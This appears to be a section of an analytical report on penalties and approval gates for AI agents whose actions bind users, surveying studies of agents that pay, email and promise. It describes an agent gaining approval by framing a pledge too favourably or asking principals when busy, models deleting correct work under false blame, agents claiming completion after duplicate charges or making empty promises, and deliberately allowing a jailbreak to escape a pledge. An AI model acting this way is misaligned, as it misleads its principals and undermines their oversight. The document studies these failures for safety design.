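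Designers could also keep the original measures and make smaller changes. For example, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states using human feedback, which can lower the penalty for the pledge. But the weights don't depend on who can reach each state. When only the agent can cancel the pledge, the agent can still reach every state, so the RR penalty is 0 whatever the weights are.

Weights are more useful in the power measure, which already counts people's options. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by a learned estimate of how likely people are to have it, instead of counting all goals equally. The faster the robot updates this estimate, the more it behaves like an ordinary assistant. In the example with 21 goals, the robot would make the pledge if each goal involving the rival had less than 0.6 times the weight of a goal involving the buyer.

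Another change is to exempt commitments that the principals have approved from the penalty. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an AI whose only aim is to help its principals guide and correct it. It would ask for advice before making irreversible or ambiguous decisions. Signing a contract that nobody can cancel would clearly be irreversible.

No penalty weight β worked in the earlier example, because β had to be below 10 for the agent to make the pledge and above 15 to stop it from damaging the warehouse for 3 points. If approval removed the penalty on the pledge, a β of 20 would let the agent make the pledge and still stop it from damaging the warehouse.

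The exemption also gives the agent a motive to obtain approval. With β at 20, it would otherwise take the ordinary deal, so its principals' approval gains it 6 points. The agent may describe the pledge too favourably or ask when they are busy. A truthfulness objective helps only partly, since true statements can mislead. Nayebi relies on the AUP penalty to stop an agent from using misleading truths to bring about irreversible outcomes, and the exemption would remove that penalty just when the agent asks for approval.

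Asking for confirmation guards against simple slips. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the 2026 version, the robot asks for one confirmation before it acts, which raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. The extra question doesn't help someone who has misjudged the deal and confirms the same mistake.

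Principals can also change their minds after they approve. If they need every party's consent to cancel, they may have to pay the buyer to release them. An agent that seeks approval should therefore state who will be able to cancel and at what cost. The table at the start of this section gives this information, which the RR penalty doesn't reveal.

### Have the value judgements come back?

Part of the appeal of RR and AUP was that designers didn't have to say what people care about. With all these repairs, they have to supply more information. Nayebi's design requires them to list auxiliary rewards that cover the options worth protecting. Heitzig and Potham's requires a set of goals, a model of human behaviour and a decision about how strongly to protect the people with the least power. Designers also need feedback to weight states, and somebody to decide what to approve. A critic could say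 that designers who could supply all this might as well have written a better task reward.

But the original measures also involved such choices. Whether an AUP agent signed the pledge depended on which auxiliary rewards its designers had picked.

The best reply is that some of the repairs need much less than a full account of human values. Whether the principals can cancel a contract is a question of fact about its terms and who holds the keys, and an agent can answer it without knowing why they might want to cancel. Approval does require a value judgement, but the people entitled to make that judgement are the ones who make it, and they only have to judge a single contract whose terms they can read.

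This reply is weaker when applied to weights and sets of goals. Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot mostly needs to understand how the world works and how people pursue their goals, without knowing which goals they have. But in the pledge example, the robot's decision depended on whether the rival's orders counted as ten goals or one, and no fact about how the world works determines which count is right.

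## Language-model agents that promise, buy and send

Commercial AI agents already commonly ask their principals, the users, to approve commitments, which is one of the repairs for relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP). These agents run on language models and act through *tool calls*, which are requests to outside software to do things such as charge a card or send an email. Many of these calls bind the user to somebody else.

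### Asking before buying or sending

OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that work across the apps their users connect. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. Other people will rely on those meetings and arrangements. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus subscribers in December 2026. Plus users in the US also gained Wallet, a feature that completes purchases with the user's approval.

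OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes user-defined limits on what a dot can do on its own, custom rules, and a separate check before a dot acts. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. But pausing a dot would not by itself cancel a hotel room it had already booked. Whether the booking can be cancelled depends on the hotel's terms.

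Earlier OpenAI agents had similar rules. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Futurism, its web-browsing agent Operator was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. For the later ChatGPT agent, OpenAI required users to confirm high-impact actions and supervise the agent on certain sites, but warned that these measures did not remove all risk.

A proposal in Fortune (2026) would check an agent's purchases at payment. The agent's provider would digitally sign a record of what the user has authorized, and the retailer would compare each purchase with that record. If the agent passed the job to another agent, the original limit would still apply.

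Such a record could also help in bargaining by letting the seller of a house verify the agent's price limit, though the user could still raise that limit later. Showing the record could hurt the user, because a seller who saw a limit of $20,000 would know to ask for that much.

### What a label on a tool can catch

One way to decide when an agent should ask the user before acting is to label each tool by its effects. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses four labels in a simulated office and online shop. A *pure* tool only computes, a *read* tool looks at information without changing it, and a *write* tool makes a change that can be corrected later. A *destructive* tool makes an irreversible change, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Before using a destructive tool, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user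 to confirm it.

The labels depend on an action's consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. Placing an order and cancelling one are both labelled destructive, so the user has to approve making the commitment and also withdrawing from it.

This check is much simpler than RR or AUP. Designers choose the label in advance, so the agent does not have to compare the future with a baseline or estimate what it could still achieve. The check also has no penalty weight. The agent must ask the user first, no matter how much reward the action would bring, and it loses no reward once the user agrees.

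The table compares the two approaches using the business from the escrow example, with 10 units of cash that the agent can't replace. Each state records the cash balance and how the agent runs the business, but not which messages the agent has sent. The RR penalties are undiscounted and are new calculations, not experimental results.

| Action | Must the agent ask? | RR penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 unit | yes | 0.09 |
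| Pay 5 units | yes | 0.45 |
| Email a buyer to say thank you | yes | 0 |
| Email a buyer a promise never to supply its rival | yes | 0 |
| Put a meeting with a buyer in the calendar | no | 0 |
| Start a free trial that will cost 1 unit unless cancelled | probably not | 0.09 with a long enough inaction rollout |

The label applies to both payments regardless of size, while RR penalizes the larger one more. RR also does better on the free trial. Signing up is easy to correct, so it would probably be labeled a write, and the later charge involves no new tool call to check. RR includes that charge if its inaction rollout runs past the end of the trial.

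Neither approach detects the promise. Relative reachability gives it a penalty of 0 because the agent can still supply the rival. If designers doubled the number of states to record whether the agent had sent the email, sending it would make half of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. But the thank-you note would then have the same penalty.

The label makes the agent ask before it sends the promise, which is enough if the user reads the email carefully. But the agent also asks before every thank-you note. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that people may ignore such requests when they are too frequent. A user who gets tired of them may also let the agent send emails without asking, and the promise then goes out unchecked. The buyer may lease machinery because of the promise. If the agent later supplies the rival, the user may lose the buyer's trust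 or face a lawsuit.

A check for promises would have to read each message and predict who will rely on it. A second model could do some of this work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applied an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents and kept their rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target.

Labels also help only if agents act on them. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has labels for read-only and destructive tools, but they are only advisory. Before training, one small model in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation. Training taught small models to ask first. But the models that never saw the labels had learned which tool names required confirmation, and they asked much less often when the tools were unfamiliar.

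### A gate on irreversible actions

Software outside the model can enforce such a rule by withholding the tool call. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents falsely accused of a mistake. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent either takes over work that is already correct or does the work itself and verifies it. It then receives a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent can't access the system containing the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

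In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate settings for a fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that no replacement certificate existed but deleted the settings anyway, taking the site's secure service offline. The 14 models tested damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of their runs.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on two of the models, each running in four different agent programs.

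| Remedy | Runs that damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89% |
| A written rule to present new evidence before undoing verified work | 13.15% |
| A gate that withholds irreversible calls until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.91% |
| The same gate, used only when the agent seems to be giving in or ignoring evidence | 10.82% |

The gates prevented only slightly more damage than the written rule did, but a gate can stop an agent that has already accepted the blame.

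The results suggest that a commitment is weak if only the model itself enforces it. A seller could blame an agent's price limit for an invented problem, and the agent might drop the limit. An accusation from someone in authority did the most harm, on average, of the kinds of pressure that Mao and colleagues compared, so a seller might gain by posing as the agent's principal. With a gate, the seller would have to produce evidence or persuade the user.

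But the agents in these tests were undoing technical work, not making or breaking agreements. Every accusation was also false, so the results don't show how often a gate would block a justified correction the principals wanted. An agent that resists false accusations by resisting every accusation would be less corrigible. A user who believes a false accusation can also let the action through by confirming it.

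### One approval, two orders

A user may pay twice even after carefully approving a purchase. Suppose an agent sends a request to charge a card and gets no response. It checks the records, finds no charge and tries again. The first request was only delayed, so both charges go through.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on faults like this in 25,930 episodes. The agents used six simulated services for tasks such as billing customers, sending emails and launching software. Li counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

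The strongest models repeated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when they could check whether it had worked. Duplicate actions occurred in 56% of episodes when the first request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates caused by delayed requests unless there is a known limit on the delay. Until a delayed request arrives, the records look exactly as they would if it had been lost. An agent that always finishes the task must eventually try again, and it will produce a duplicate if the first request arrives late enough.

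The solution is an *idempotency key*, a code attached to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. When every service that changed something accepted these keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents needed the keys partly because they rarely noticed duplicates. They reported completing the task in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

A confirmation rule may not help here, because a user who hears that the first attempt failed will probably approve a second. RR doesn't help either, because it doesn't distinguish a necessary second attempt from a duplicate. In the example with 10 units of cash, paying 1 unit has a penalty of 0.09 whether the previous payment failed or succeeded.

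Li's agents were trying to act exactly once, so the duplicates were accidents. Emailing the same promise twice usually doesn't bind the user any further, but ordering a machine twice may oblige the user to buy two.

### Promises with nothing behind them

An agent can also make a promise that binds nobody. A chatbot that says it will remind the user tomorrow may have no way to run again before the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. The researchers gave models 293 requests, such as for reminders and return calls, in five setups. One had no tools, another had only basic tools such as a clock, and the other three added either a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff.

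Four open-weight models, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9% of their responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. The automatic checker raised some false alarms, but after allowing for these, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate at 31.5% or more. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses, but it was also the judge.

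Giving the open-weight models a scheduler reduced their failures to 14.8%, but some still promised reminders without using it. Telling the models what they could do after the conversation ended cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite it if it contained an unsupported promise was more effective.

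If an agent promises a reminder it can't send, the user relies on the promise, perhaps by not setting an alarm. Unlike a binding commitment, though, this empty promise doesn't require the agent to give up or arrange anything, so RR and AUP give it a penalty of 0. Scheduling a real reminder changes what the agent can do later, so AUP may penalize a promise the agent can keep while giving the empty one no penalty.

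Tang and colleagues considered only promises an agent makes to its user. They excluded text it writes on the user's behalf, such as an email to a customer, so their figures don't show how often agents make empty promises to counterparties. Those promises would be harder to detect. A checker can look at an agent's tools to see whether it can send a reminder, but whether a firm can deliver by Friday depends on its stock and staff.

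### Information that is better left unread

Kovalenko and Redchych's agents can use read tools without asking, because reading normally changes nothing. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models notice when reading removes an option. Zhang used 60 invented worlds in which the agent can travel back in time once but can't change anything it has already read about.

In one world, a dance can take place only if a golden dragon's head was on the troupe's van. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded it, and the agent can go back and load it. The agent also needs to read a notice to learn which gate to send the troupe to. If it reads only the notice, it always succeeds. But if it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, it has a 70% chance of seeing the head still in the hall. It then can't load the head, so its overall chance of success falls to 30%.

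Five models played 20,520 episodes. In the 30 worlds where the agent should have left one record unread, DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. For three of the models, a one-sentence reminder that reading could make some changes impossible prevented a third to a half of these mistakes. Repeating the reminder beside every record reduced their mistakes to between 1% and 6% of episodes. These three models could apparently work out the consequences but often didn't without a reminder.

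RR with an exact model of this world would penalize reading the photo, since the agent expects to lose access to some states. The penalty would not apply if all reading were labeled harmless. Similarly, if an agent in a negotiation opens an offer and the other side gets a read receipt, the agent can no longer act as though the offer never arrived. Nobody in Zhang's worlds responds to what the agent reads, so the study shows that models can overlook the loss of an option but does not test whether they would give one up to influence somebody.

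### Commitment devices and an undo button

Chan and colleagues want systems outside the agents, which they call *agent infrastructure*, to handle both commitments and mistakes. They compare these systems to traffic lights, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. Two of their nine proposals are commitment devices, which help agents keep agreements, and *rollbacks*, which undo what agents have done.

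The commitment devices include escrow, legal contracts, smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically) and assurance contracts, in which each person's pledge takes effect only if enough others join. Agents could use these to fund shared projects, or to agree that, as long as others do the same, they will not build AI systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards.

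Chan and colleagues also warn that an agent that misunderstands its user might commit money to a project the user doesn't support. They add that a commitment built into an agent's own program may fail because the user can shut the agent down. Smart contracts avoid that weakness, but they can't enforce terms about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, without a reliable digital source of information.

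Rollbacks would work like a bank's reversal of a fraudulent payment. They could protect a user whose agent malfunctions or is hijacked. But merchants may resist them, because demand is hard to predict when customers can undo their orders. Rollbacks may also make users less careful about supervising their agents, so Chan and colleagues suggest making users bear some of the cost, for example through insurance with a deductible.

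The two aims conflict if the user can undo an agreement at will. To illustrate with new figures, suppose the buyer in the exclusivity pledge gains 6 points by investing if the pledge holds and loses 4 if the supplier undoes it. The buyer invests only if it thinks the chance of the pledge being undone is below 60%. If the supplier can undo the pledge whenever the rival makes a better offer, the buyer may well put the chance above 60%.

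The conflict is much smaller if the parties agree in advance when a rollback is allowed. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two users let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent *jailbroke* the other, or tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. The condition protects each side from being cheated but doesn't let either back out because it has found a better deal. It might also make them more willing to trade.

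This works only if users can't fake the condition. A user who regrets a deal could claim that the agent was tricked. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor might certify whether an attack happened, but the auditor may need the agent's private records. Their paper also leaves open how people might abuse rollbacks.

RR would also misjudge this arrangement, because the agent's best way back to an unpledged state might be deliberately letting the other side jailbreak it. If the agent could reliably arrange this, the undiscounted penalty for the exclusivity pledge would fall from 3/5 to 0, even though its principals would have no legitimate way to cancel the pledge.

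Some commitments are hard to undo under any rules. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to legal identities, which could help show that an agent made a contract for a particular principal and might settle who is responsible for a promise in an email. But if a buyer has already turned away other suppliers because of the promise, retracting the email won't bring them back, and the user may be able to offer only compensation.
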